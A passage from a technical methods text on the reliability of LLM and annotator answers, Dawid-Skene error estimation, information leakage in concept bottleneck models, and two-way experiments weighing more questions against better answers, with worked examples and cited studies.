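| 2 | 0.75 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.485 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.500 |
| No random error | 1.00 | 0.516 |

Most of the gain comes early. Five replies recover almost three quarters of the lost correlation, and the next five add only 0.015.

The formula also works for different answerers, with r as their average pairwise correlation. *CoEval* (2026) uses it this way for a panel of models. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine human raters had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The formula gives a reliability of 0.996 for their combined ratings, which matches the study's own estimate.

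### When the errors are not independent

Both formulas assume that the errors in different replies are unrelated, and Spearman-Brown also assumes that the replies are interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies Spearman-Brown to models from different companies, treats interchangeability as only approximate, and calls the result an upper-bound estimate.

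Suppose 60% of the variance in a question's answers recurs across wordings, 20% comes from the way a wording affects particular inputs, and 20% is sampling noise. A builder who repeats one wording will find a test-retest correlation of 0.8, because the wording's effects recur too. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.95 for the average of five replies. But only 0.71 of that average's variance would recur under a new wording, and no number of repetitions can raise this share above 0.75. Asking once in each of five wordings would raise it to 0.88 with the same number of replies.

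The choice also affects the correction for attenuation. With a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.45, which estimates A∞ for a single wording. With a reliability of 0.6, it becomes 0.52, which estimates A∞ for an average over many wordings. Both estimates are legitimate, but they divide the answering loss differently.

More generally, if the errors in any two replies correlate at ρ, averaging k replies reduces error only as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five replies are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. Errors can easily correlate like this when the replies come from several models that learned from similar data.

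The correction also becomes unstable when reliability is low. An observed correlation of 0.60 and a reliability of 0.30 give a corrected value of 1.10, which is impossible. Either the reliability estimate is too low or an assumption is wrong, and capping the result at 1 would hide the problem.

### Extrapolating to A∞

The single-question formulas don't directly give A∞ for a readout with many questions, because related questions already make up for one another's errors. The builder therefore needs the curve of score against k. At each k, averaging the scores from several random selections of replies is better than using only the first k replies, because a single selection may score well by chance.

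With one question, the curve has an exact form:

1/A_k² = (1/A∞²) × (1 + (1 − r) / (r k))

Plotting 1/A_k² against 1/k therefore gives a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/A∞². In the example, 1/A_k² is 6.25 for one reply and 4.25 for five. The line meets the axis at 3.75, so A∞ = 0.516.

With many questions, the line is only an approximation, but it usually becomes better as k grows. If the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/k, a simple estimate is

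A∞ ≈ 2A_2k − A_k

Extrapolating from the table's scores for five and ten replies gives 0.515, almost the right value. Extrapolating from the scores for one and two replies gives only 0.494, so using very few replies underestimates the random-error loss.

For a linear readout, the builder can also correct the covariance matrix directly. Independent random errors add to the variance of each answer but not to the covariance between answers to different questions. Subtracting each question's noise variance before fitting therefore gives the weights for error-free answers. In the earlier example about research and percentages, this brings the weight on percentages back to zero. With hundreds of overlapping questions, however, small mistakes in the reliability estimates can make the weights very wrong, so the curve is usually safer.

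### Averages, majority votes and weighted votes

A majority vote can be better or worse than an average, depending on why the replies disagree. If the true answer is clearly yes or no and each reply is wrong at random 11.5% of the time, the average of five replies correlates at 0.94 with the true answer. The majority vote reaches 0.97, because one or two wrong replies shift the average without changing the majority.

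But borderline texts also produce mixed replies, and then the share of "yes" replies is informative. Suppose the probability of "yes" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across texts, and the target rises in proportion to it. The average of five replies then correlates with the target at 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the majority vote. Storing the individual replies lets the builder try both rules. The Spearman-Brown formula applies only to the average, so the builder needs to measure the reliability of a majority vote separately.

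Weighted voting helps when some answerers are more accurate than others. If their errors are independent and each answerer is as likely to get a true "yes" wrong as a true "no", the best weight for an answerer with error rate e is ln((1 − e) / e). This weight is 2.20 for an error rate of 10% and 0.85 for 30%, so one answerer with a 10% error rate outvotes two with 30%, but not three.

A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a measured error rate. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that language models tend to be overconfident and that the most overconfident ones dominate a combined answer. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven models scored company transcripts, and pairs of models agreed no better on the texts where both reported high confidence.

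### Estimating error rates without true answers

The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates each answerer's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. It assumes that the answerers' errors are independent once the true answer is known. In the yes/no case, it works as follows:

1. Give each text a provisional probability that its true answer is "yes", such as the share of answerers who chose "yes".
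2. Use these probabilities to estimate the overall yes-rate and each answerer's sensitivity and specificity. A text with probability 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a "yes" case and 0.2 of a "no" case.
3. Use the new error rates and Bayes' rule to update the probability for each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose step 2 gives a yes-rate of 20%. Answerer A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, while B and C each have 0.70 and 0.80. For a text where A answers "yes" and the others "no", step 3 compares two products:

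"yes": 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0162

"no": 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.0102

The probability of "yes" is 0.0162 / (0.0162 + 0.0102) = 0.61, so A's answer wins although the majority is against it.

We can estimate how well each answerer correlates with the truth without having true answers, because when errors are independent, the correlation between two answerers is the product of their correlations with the truth. If A correlates with both B and C at 0.6, and B and C correlate at 0.4, then A's squared correlation with the truth is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.9. The same calculation gives a squared correlation of 0.4 for both B and C.

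Two answerers are not enough to estimate error rates from agreement alone, because they provide three independent frequencies and the model has five unknowns: the yes-rate and two error rates for each answerer. Three answerers provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to just two LLM classifiers, so it needs outside information. It starts from 400 human annotations and assumes in advance that the classifiers are usually right.

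The method's biggest weakness is shared errors. If B and C always give identical answers, including mistakes, the same calculation gives each a correlation of 1 with the truth and attributes every disagreement to errors by A. *IFRS Compliance Verification* raises this objection to using the method with language models, because they share training data and have similar designs. If all the answerers misread a question in the same way, the method treats the misreading as the truth. Dawid-Skene answers therefore estimate A∞ and can't replace the oracle answers needed for O.

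Some texts are also harder than others, so even unrelated models tend to fail on the same ones. A later statistical model, GLAD, estimates the difficulty of each item as well as the ability of each answerer. Camuffo and colleagues suggest starting with a majority vote and moving to Dawid-Skene or GLAD if kappa is low. But low agreement also makes the estimates harder to make, because the answers contain less information about the truth.

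A small set of known answers helps a lot. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, fixes the true labels for a trusted subset and uses each annotator's mistakes on that subset as the starting error rates. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) compares several rules for combining language models' answers when the correct answers are unknown. It reports that its own methods, which also use information about how the models' answers relate to one another, were more accurate than Dawid-Skene.

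### How consistent language models are

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models scored responses to 29 questions 50 times each. The intraclass correlation, which here is the reliability of a single score, was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging five scores would raise these to 0.87 and 0.94. The models gave numerical scores, so their yes/no answers might be more or less stable.

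Pass-or-fail decisions were more consistent in *PPTBench* (2026), where a model judged reconstructed slides. The majority decision from three runs matched the majority decision from three further runs in 192 of 200 cases. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) found moderate to substantial agreement across five runs on a more subjective task, labelling distorted thinking in texts. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers.

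Repetition can improve accuracy as well as consistency. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared models' ratings with human judgments and found that the majority rating from three runs was more accurate than the average single run. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, it was also more accurate than the best of the three runs. Turning off sampling lowered accuracy, so a deterministic setting can both hide errors and cause more of them. In *Introducing HALC* (2025), two Mistral models each coded 100 comments with 100 prompts, 50 times per prompt, and repetition stabilised all the accuracy and agreement measures.

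A prompt's wording can change a model's answers even when sampling is off. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 equivalent prompts for sorting 500 questions by the type of answer they expect, such as a person or a location. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt. The worst prompt began "If someone asks the following question", and the best told the model to examine the question's meaning. Repeating either prompt would have revealed almost none of this variation.

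On average, two prompts gave the same label for 71% of the questions. Agreement rose to nearly 90% when Liu compared majority votes over five prompts, and to about 95% with ten. Accuracy also rose by about 9%. The 95% figure may be somewhat too high because two sets of ten prompts drawn from the same 20 are likely to overlap.

On a second task, rating the truth of political claims on a six-point scale, accuracy was only about 30% when Liu required an exact match, but it hardly changed with the wording of the prompt. The models mostly made the same mistakes whatever the prompt, and Liu warns that a majority vote can reinforce such errors.

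Changing the model often has a larger effect. Boustanifar and Mansouri gave seven models from different companies the same instructions and had them score 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and analysts. Across 13 measures, the rank correlation between models averaged 0.52, ranging from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for the proportion of specific words, with integrity at 0.32. Of the variance in scores, 34% came from differences between transcripts that were consistent across models, 33% from some models scoring higher overall than others, and 32% from further differences in how models scored particular transcripts.

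On these average figures, a single model has a relative reliability of 0.52 and an absolute reliability of 0.34. Averaging seven models would raise these to about 0.88 and 0.79. The seven-model average reached a relative reliability of 0.80 on ten of the 13 individual measures, but reached that level of absolute reliability on only five. The ranking of texts therefore becomes stable with fewer models than the scores do, and a builder who changes the panel of models should refit the readout.

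The study used inexpensive models available in November 2025. Boustanifar and Mansouri report that newer frontier models disagreed less but that a substantial gap remained.

Camuffo and colleagues report much worse agreement between six models, with an average kappa of 0.026. This figure is weak evidence about reliability because the models repeatedly judged the same pair of business descriptions. When the input never changes, kappa will be close to zero for any models whose replies vary independently. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first description every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second in 85% of its replies, which is more informative than the kappa.

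Adding models to a vote doesn't always help. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared models with crowd workers on harmful election-related posts. A majority vote of three models generally improved agreement with the workers, especially when the models came from different families, but a vote of five agreed slightly less. An extra model can make a vote worse if it is weaker than the others or repeats their mistakes.

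The question itself may also cause low reliability. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the annotation tasks of 14 published studies. Where people agreed well with one another, all but one of the models agreed with people at 0.47 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that adjusts for chance. Where people agreed poorly, the same models reached only 0.29 to 0.44. A clearer definition might help in such cases, but it does not guarantee consistent answers. Boustanifar and Mansouri's least consistent measure had the most explicit rule, which was to count the specific words and divide by the length of the text.

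## When answer probabilities carry more than the answer

A soft answer can help predict the target even when the true answer does not. Two birds may have the same breast pattern, yet a network may give "solid breast pattern" a probability of 0.62 for one and 0.71 for the other because the photographs differ in some other way. A readout trained on many photographs can learn that the lower values usually belong to one species. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024), a decision tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers using yes/no answers, but it could by checking whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" was below 70%.

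This kind of leakage arises in three steps:

1. The answerer computes a score from many features of the input and turns it into a probability. The score reflects how far the input is from the boundary between "yes" and "no".
2. Inputs with the same true answer lie at different distances from that boundary, partly because of features the question does not ask about.
3. If some of those features are related to the target, the readout learns to use the differences in probability.

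The answerer never has to see the target, so training it separately from the readout doesn't prevent leakage.

### Answers that predict what they should not

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that answer probabilities can carry more than the answer. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always "no" and could not predict parity better than chance. A readout trained on the two probabilities was still 69% accurate. Both probabilities correlated with position along the main direction in which the images varied (−0.72 and −0.67), and that position predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

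Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared soft and hard answers on tasks designed to separate leakage from useful doubt. They predicted each label from the three training examples with the most similar answers. For the last column of the table, they used *Monte-Carlo dropout*, which repeats a prediction with different random parts of the network switched off. They converted each of these predictions to yes or no, then averaged the results.

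| Task | Soft answers | Hard answers | Averaged hard answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer unrelated to the label | 0.856 | 0.495 | 0.497 |
| True answer always "no" | 0.981 | 0.474 | 0.487 |
| Odd or even, with the two named digits removed | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.502 |
| Label depends on whether the answer is clear | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.952 |

In the first task, the inputs are points in four clusters. The two "yes" clusters have different labels and lie at different distances from the boundary, and so do the two "no" clusters. The probability therefore reveals the label, although the answer does not. Thresholding the probability removes the information about distance and returns accuracy to chance.

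In the last task, unlike the others, the concept is impossible to determine for one of the two labels. Hard answers lose this information, but averaged hard answers keep most of it. An input far from the boundary gets the same answer on nearly every repetition, so its average is close to 0 or 1 regardless of its exact distance. Averaging the probabilities instead left the leakage almost unchanged, with accuracies of 0.837 and 0.979 on the first two tasks.

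Repeated replies from a language model don't always have this protection. If the model samples "yes" with a probability of 0.62, the share of "yes" replies approaches 0.62, so the average contains any information that was in the probability. A∞ can then include leakage that single replies largely hide, which makes the random-error loss look too large and the misreading loss too small. Taking the most likely reply under each of several wordings is closer to Lockhart and colleagues' method.

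### How leakage hides missing questions

In the earlier invented example, the coverage loss was 0.06 and the answering loss was 0.08, with 0.04 of it from misreading. If leakage added 0.05 to both A∞ and A₁, the answering loss would fall to 0.03 and the misreading loss to −0.01, while the coverage loss would stay at 0.06. But a builder without oracle answers would see only that the total gap had fallen from 0.14 to 0.09, and might conclude that the question list was nearly complete.

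Mahinpei and colleagues report all the scores needed to see this in a small synthetic task. The data have two features and three mutually exclusive concepts, and the label depends on a boundary that cuts across the concepts.

| Input to the readout | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original features | 99.3% |
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, unbounded scores | 95.9% |
| Predicted concepts, scores between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |

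With unbounded scores, the coverage loss is 24.8 points and the answering loss is −21.4 points, which leaves a visible gap of 3.4 points. The concept predictor was right only 87% of the time, so its advantage over the true concepts can't come from better answers. Restricting the scores to between 0 and 1 changed the answering loss to −15 points, although the questions stayed the same.

Leakage tends to be worse when an important question is missing. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label is "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers are positive. The natural questions are whether each number is positive. If only two of these questions are answered, true answers determine the label when they agree, but leave "yes" and "no" equally likely when they differ. The best possible AUC from two true answers is therefore 0.875, which matches the measured value.

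A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two entries predicted the missing answer with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas an entry that contained only its own concept would score 0.5. When the list included all three concepts, the entries still predicted one another's concepts, but with AUCs of about 0.65. Mahinpei and colleagues also added an unnamed third entry to the incomplete list, hoping it would absorb the missing concept. It did not do so consistently, and the two named entries still predicted the missing answer with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

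Information theory explains why completeness matters. Let t be the vector of true answers, s the recorded soft answers, x the input and y the target. The recorded answers are computed from the input, so

I(y; s | t) ≤ I(y; x | t)

The right-hand side of the inequality is what the input reveals about the target beyond the true answers, which is also what better questions could add. If it is zero, leakage can't add information about the target, but a linear readout may still benefit because leaked information can be easier for it to use. In line with the inequality, Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that measured leakage on the CUB bird dataset fell as they added groups of concepts.

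The most extreme case comes from *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025). The task was to identify an object's shape from concepts describing its other properties, using MPI3D, a set of images of objects whose properties are known exactly. An ordinary network identified the shape 100% of the time, and a concept bottleneck model 99.9%. All the models predicted the concepts perfectly, so their hard answers were the same as the oracle answers.

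A bottleneck that passed only hard answers to its readout reached 24.2%, so the coverage loss was about 76 points. Leakage in the ordinary bottleneck hid almost all of this loss.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed that stricter design, the hard bottleneck, in 2022 as a remedy for leakage. According to Almudévar and colleagues, the 2022 work also introduced an autoregressive version that models how the concepts depend on one another. This version produced the 24.2%. Modelling those dependencies can make the answers more consistent with one another, but it can't add a concept missing from the list.

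### Degree and doubt

Soft answers can score higher without leakage because probabilities can also express degree or doubt. If graded oracle answers predict the target as well as the soft answers do, there is no need to assume leakage.

Doubt needs a separate check because a probability near 0.5 can be useful for a legitimate reason. Some medical records leave it unclear whether the patient smokes, and the missing information may itself help predict the target. The builder can make this explicit by adding the question "Does the record leave it unclear whether the patient smokes?" If the original probability still improves the prediction once the readout has the true answers to both questions, doubt does not fully explain why it helps.

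Calibration, which adjusts probabilities to match observed frequencies, doesn't remove leakage. Even if 70% of the inputs that receive 0.7 have the true answer "yes", that value may still be more common for one target class than another among inputs with the same true answer. Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrated the probabilities in their tree, and the tree still separated the woodpeckers.

### Measures of leakage

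The most direct measure is the amount of information that the soft answers add about the target once the true answers are known:

I(y; s | t) = H(y | t) − H(y | s, t)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty. The measure is often written as I(y; soft answers | hard answers), where "hard" refers to the true yes/no answers, not the answerer's own thresholded ones.

Suppose two species are equally common and have identical true answers, so the true answers leave one bit of uncertainty about the species. If the probability of a solid breast pattern is below 0.70 for 90% of one species and 10% of the other, checking that threshold reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the leakage is at least 0.53 bits.

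In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate the two uncertainties with two classifiers. One predicts the target from the true answers, and the other from the true and recorded answers together. After calibrating both, they estimate leakage by subtracting the second classifier's average log loss from the first's. On synthetic data, the estimate usually fell as expected when they reduced the leakage. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable results.

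Some estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be. Makonnen and colleagues attribute this to noise and the limits of the estimator. A builder who gets a negative value should report it rather than set it to zero, because averaging only the positive errors would exaggerate leakage.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's tree gives a more local estimate. It first splits the data by true answers until no useful split remains, then tests whether the soft answers can split any of the resulting groups. The drop in uncertainty from splitting a group is that group's leakage. In one group of handwritten digits, the probability that a digit was long supplied 0.23 bits and raised accuracy from 45% to 58%. The builder can thus see which question leaks and for which inputs.

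A builder can also separate the leakage that thresholding removes from the leakage that survives it. If h is the vector of thresholded answers, then

I(y; s | t) = I(y; h | t) + I(y; s | t, h)

The first term on the right is the leakage still present in the hard answers, and the second is the leakage that thresholding removes. Using I(y; s | h), which does not condition on the true answers, would be misleading. A "yes" with probability 0.51 is more likely to be wrong than one with probability 0.99, so part of that quantity is legitimate information about the true answer.

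Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage in individual entries. *Concept-task leakage* means that a recorded answer contains more information about the target than its true answer does. *Inter-concept leakage* means that it contains more information about another concept than its true answer does. For questions i and j, the two conditions are

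concept-task: I(s_i; y) > I(t_i; y)

inter-concept: I(s_i; t_j) > I(t_i; t_j)

These comparisons can miss leakage because wrong answers reduce the left-hand side. If errors remove 0.1 bits of information about the target and leakage adds 0.1 bits, the two sides of the first comparison are equal. The conditional measure, I(y; s | t), avoids this problem.

The conditional measure misses inter-concept leakage. If the entry for wing colour also contains the answer about beak shape, the measure doesn't count that information as long as beak shape is in the list, because t already contains it. This leakage can still make up for a wrong answer about beak shape and give wing colour too much weight.

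Almudévar and colleagues use another measure, which requires known properties that the builder left out of the question list. Their *uncertainty reduction ratio* is the share of the uncertainty about such a property that the representation removes once the true concepts are known. On MPI3D, it averaged 28% for an ordinary bottleneck, 35% for a standard network and 43% for a concept embedding model. So a model with named concepts can contain more information about the omitted properties than a model without them.

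| Measure | What it detects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| I(y; s \| t) | Everything the recorded answers add about the target | Also counts degree and doubt unless t includes them |
| Concept-task comparison | Extra information about the target in one entry | Wrong answers can cancel it |
| Inter-concept comparison | Answers to other questions in one entry | The extra information may not affect the target |
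| Uncertainty reduction ratio | Known properties missing from the list | Needs labels for those properties |

### Answer heads trained on an opaque encoder

Distilled systems such as CQG-MBQA make leakage easy because all their answers come from the same opaque embedding. If the classifier heads are linear and there are enough of them, a linear readout can recover that embedding from their raw scores, as in the image models that Tapli and colleagues examined. Each entry in the vector then has a named question, but the vector as a whole contains everything in the embedding. Turning the scores into probabilities doesn't remove this information, because the conversion can be reversed.

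Thresholding reduces each answer to one bit, which records the side of the boundary the embedding lies on. But many such bits can locate an embedding quite precisely. Suppose the boundaries are random and pass through the origin. Two embeddings at an angle of θ degrees then get different answers to a fraction θ/180 of the questions on average, so counting the differences gives an estimate of the angle. For embeddings 60 degrees apart, the standard error is about 16 degrees with 29 questions, 3.3 degrees with 674 and 0.85 degrees with 10,000.

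Mahinpei and colleagues tested meaningless concepts of this kind by drawing random boundaries through images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They then predicted whether each digit was even.

| Random concepts | Hard labels | Soft predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network using the pixels directly reached 99%. The hard labels lost much of the information, but predictions from them were still far better than guessing, even though the concepts were meaningless.

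Researchers disagree about whether to call this leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may be a problem whatever the answer format. Parisini and colleagues say that, by definition, hard bottlenecks can't leak if the concept predictor has no access to the task and the readout receives only binary values. Under the conditional measure, the results in the hard column don't count as leakage, because the labels are the true answers to meaningless questions. But Parisini and colleagues' claim is too strong for predicted answers, because a network trained only on concepts can still make different mistakes for different target classes, and thresholding preserves those mistakes.

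A representation with thousands of questions can preserve many mistakes. If the 96% agreement between CQG-MBQA's heads and the language model were accuracy, each text would have about 400 wrong answers out of 10,000. The embedding determines which answers are wrong, so the errors could help a readout identify texts on a particular topic. Correct answers also carry information from the encoder, as intended.

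Real questions are less efficient than random boundaries because many overlap and most answers are "no". CQG-MBQA's low retrieval score suggests that its answers do not capture everything an encoder does, at least when compared by cosine similarity, though a fitted readout could extract more.

For QA-Emb, the available evidence suggests that leakage from the distilled network was small. Soft answers raised the network's mean correlation only from 0.111 to 0.113, still just below that of the language model it imitated. These results don't rule out leakage in the hard answers, which could have offset a loss from imitation errors.

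The choice of threshold can also introduce leakage. The threshold with the best task performance, such as the 0.3 in Oda and colleagues' tests, may reflect the target more than the meaning of the question. It is safer to choose the threshold on a sample with known answers, without looking at the task score.

### Tests a builder can run

The easiest test is to threshold the soft answers, refit the readout and compare the scores. Without refitting, a readout trained on probabilities may perform badly on zeros and ones for reasons other than the loss of leaked information. The earlier control in *Measuring What Matters* feeds a model its own rounded answers without refitting the readout. If the score falls after refitting, the builder can use graded oracle answers to check how much of the fall is due to lost information about degree.

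Ragkousis and Parbhoo's results show how much the training method matters. They described handwritten digits by properties such as thickness, length and slant, each divided into three levels. With the same concept predictor, readouts identified 46.3% of the digits from hard answers and 52.3% from soft answers. Part of this difference may come from training the hard-answer readout on true concepts and the soft-answer readout on predictions. When they trained the concepts and the task jointly, with little weight on concept accuracy, the readout identified 98.2% of the digits from soft answers. Concept accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.4%, so the higher task score did not come from more accurate answers.

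A second test uses irrelevant questions, whose true answer is the same for every input, such as "Does the text contain a chess diagram?" for a set of podcast transcripts. If a readout trained only on these answers beats guessing on new inputs, the answers contain information about the inputs beyond the true answers. There should be as many irrelevant questions as there are questions in the real list, since leakage can grow with the number of entries.

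For distilled heads, the builder can shuffle the language model's answers among the training texts before training each head. This keeps the encoder, the number of heads and the share of "yes" answers, but removes the questions' meaning. If the shuffled heads do almost as well on the task as the real ones, most of the score comes from the encoder. Tapli and colleagues used a similar control for image models, with random strings of letters as concepts.

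The third test repeats the earlier check of what the recorded answers add to the oracle answers. It is the only test that estimates the total leakage directly. The builder first adds the thresholded answers to the oracle answers, then replaces the thresholded answers with the soft ones. The improvement from adding the thresholded answers estimates their leakage, and any further improvement from the soft answers estimates the leakage that thresholding removes. As before, a second expert's answers help to distinguish leakage from mistakes in the oracle.

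If only some questions leak, shuffling can help find them. The builder takes one question at a time, shuffles its recorded answers among inputs with the same true answer, and refits the readout. This keeps the question's error rates but breaks any other connection between its answers and the input. A large drop in the score suggests that the question leaks. But several questions may carry the same leaked information, so shuffling them together can reveal leakage that shuffling one at a time misses.

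### The dispute over removing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary in practice. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to true concepts will be inaccurate, and few people will use it. The paper calls leakage *benign* if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and is separate from the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting a concept.

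The main example uses only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with 500 additional unnamed entries identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the second model with an extra loss that measures task error when all 22 concepts are correct, which encourages the readout to use corrections. The model's accuracy then improved as users supplied correct concepts.

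The readouts also used the concepts in similar ways. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were on the same concepts in both models. Two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the model with 500 unnamed entries shared only 2.0.

The case for removing leakage is that it affects what a user can conclude from an entry and what happens when the user changes it. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks (its grade). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers this, so the entry for tumour grade may come to encode it. A doctor who corrects the grade could then accidentally change the information about spread.

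Almudévar and colleagues remove such information by penalising anything in an entry that its true concept can't predict. On MPI3D, the strictest version removed all measured leakage but lowered task accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%. On CUB, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, and some hidden information remained. They do not consider the lower accuracy a failure, because it means the predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. In some of their tests, correcting many concepts made an ordinary bottleneck less accurate, but corrections helped more reliably after they removed leakage.

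Both sides accept that removing leakage lowers accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that a partial explanation can be useful, and that leakage doesn't always stop corrections from working. But the similar concept weights don't measure how much the prediction depends on the 500 unnamed entries, and the 26-point advantage suggests it depends on them heavily. The paper also leaves aside the risk that leaked information makes a model rely on accidental patterns, treating this as a general problem of neural networks.

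The defence applies less well to existing question-answering embeddings. Their builders did not train them to keep extra information separate from the answers, and in CQG-MBQA every entry has a question as its label. A builder who needs the extra accuracy can add an opaque embedding next to the answers and report the score with and without it, so that readers can see how much the questions contribute. The extra information then does not have to be encoded in the answers.

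## Adding questions versus improving answers: the two-way experiment

A builder who wants a higher score can write more questions or get better answers to the existing ones. The gain from either step usually depends on whether the builder has already taken the other. A two-way experiment measures both on the same data:

1. Write the longest question list worth testing, and choose shorter lists from within it, such as a quarter and a half of the questions.
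2. Choose several levels of answer quality, such as single replies, averages of five replies, replies from a stronger model and oracle answers.
3. For every combination of list and answer quality, refit the readout, choose the strength of its penalty again, and score it on the same test inputs.
4. Compare the lists at each level of answer quality, and the levels of answer quality for each list.

The experiment takes fewer model calls than it seems to, because the answers to the longest list include the answers to every shorter one, and five stored replies also provide the single replies. Oracle answers are the most expensive to collect, so a builder can collect them for only a sample of the inputs. Every combination then has to use the same sample, because a readout fitted on fewer inputs tends to score lower. If the shorter lists are random selections, averaging over several selections is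 safer, since one may happen to contain the best questions.

### Averaging over both orders

This invented table extends the earlier example, in which the opaque embedding scores 0.90.

| | Actual answers | Oracle answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small list | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Large list | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Taking both steps raises the score by 0.12. If the builder adds the questions first, they contribute 0.06 and the better answers contribute the other 0.06. If the builder improves the answers first, they contribute 0.08 and the new questions only 0.04. Neither order is more correct than the other, so a fair way to divide the credit is to average them:

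questions: ½ × [(0.82 − 0.76) + (0.88 − 0.84)] = 0.05

answers: ½ × [(0.84 − 0.76) + (0.88 − 0.82)] = 0.07

The two averages always add up to the total gain. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value, and it extends to more than two changes. If the builder added a stronger readout as a third change, for example, they would need eight scores and average over six orders.

The averages measure how much each change mattered overall. The builder's next step should instead depend on the gains from the current position, which are 0.06 for new questions and 0.08 for perfect answers.

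The oracle column also shows why the larger list helped. Only 0.04 of the 0.06 gained with actual answers came from new content, which reduced the coverage loss from 0.06 to 0.02. The other 0.02 came from the answering loss falling from 0.08 to 0.06, probably because overlapping questions made up for some of one another's errors.

Perfect answers gain 0.02 less on the large list than on the small one, but this may only reflect the choice of scale. They remove 30% of the unexplained variance (one minus the squared correlation) for the small list and 31% for the large one. A builder should check whether an interaction appears on both scales before looking for a cause.

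The interaction can also go in the opposite direction, since a difficult question may add nothing when a weak model answers it but a lot when a strong model does.

### QA-Emb with more questions and better answers

An appendix table by Benara and colleagues reports something close to a two-way experiment. They scored three question lists, each containing the one before, with four sets of answers. The entries are mean correlations between predicted and measured fMRI responses. The ensemble averages the answers of both models.

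| Questions | Mistral 7B | LLaMA-3 8B | LLaMA-3 8B with worked examples | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 376 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.111 |
| 518 | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| 674 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.116 |

Going from 376 to 674 questions gained 0.001 with Mistral and 0.005 with the ensemble. Replacing Mistral with the ensemble gained 0.007 with 376 questions and 0.011 with 674. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, adding questions gained 0.003 and improving answers gained 0.009. Better answers thus helped three times as much as 298 more questions, and the new questions helped more when the answers were better.

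The pattern is uneven across the three listeners, though:

| Listener | Gain from questions | Gain from answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0015 | 0.0065 |
| Second | 0.0000 | 0.0120 |
| Third | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |

For the third listener, the two changes were equally useful. These differences are so small that swapping a few test stories could change them.

The result also depends on which question lists we compare. When we compare the 376-question list with the 518-question list, the order-averaged gains are 0.004 from adding questions and 0.007 from improving answers, with no interaction. The 142 extra questions came from two prompts, one about properties that neuroscience and psychology link to brain activity and one that included sample sentences from the stories. Adding these questions raised the score by 0.004 to 0.007 with every answerer.

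The last 156 questions came from a prompt that simply requested more diverse questions about sentences in a first-person story. Adding them changed the score by between −0.003 and +0.001. The content of the questions may therefore have mattered more than their number, but the table can't separate the two effects.

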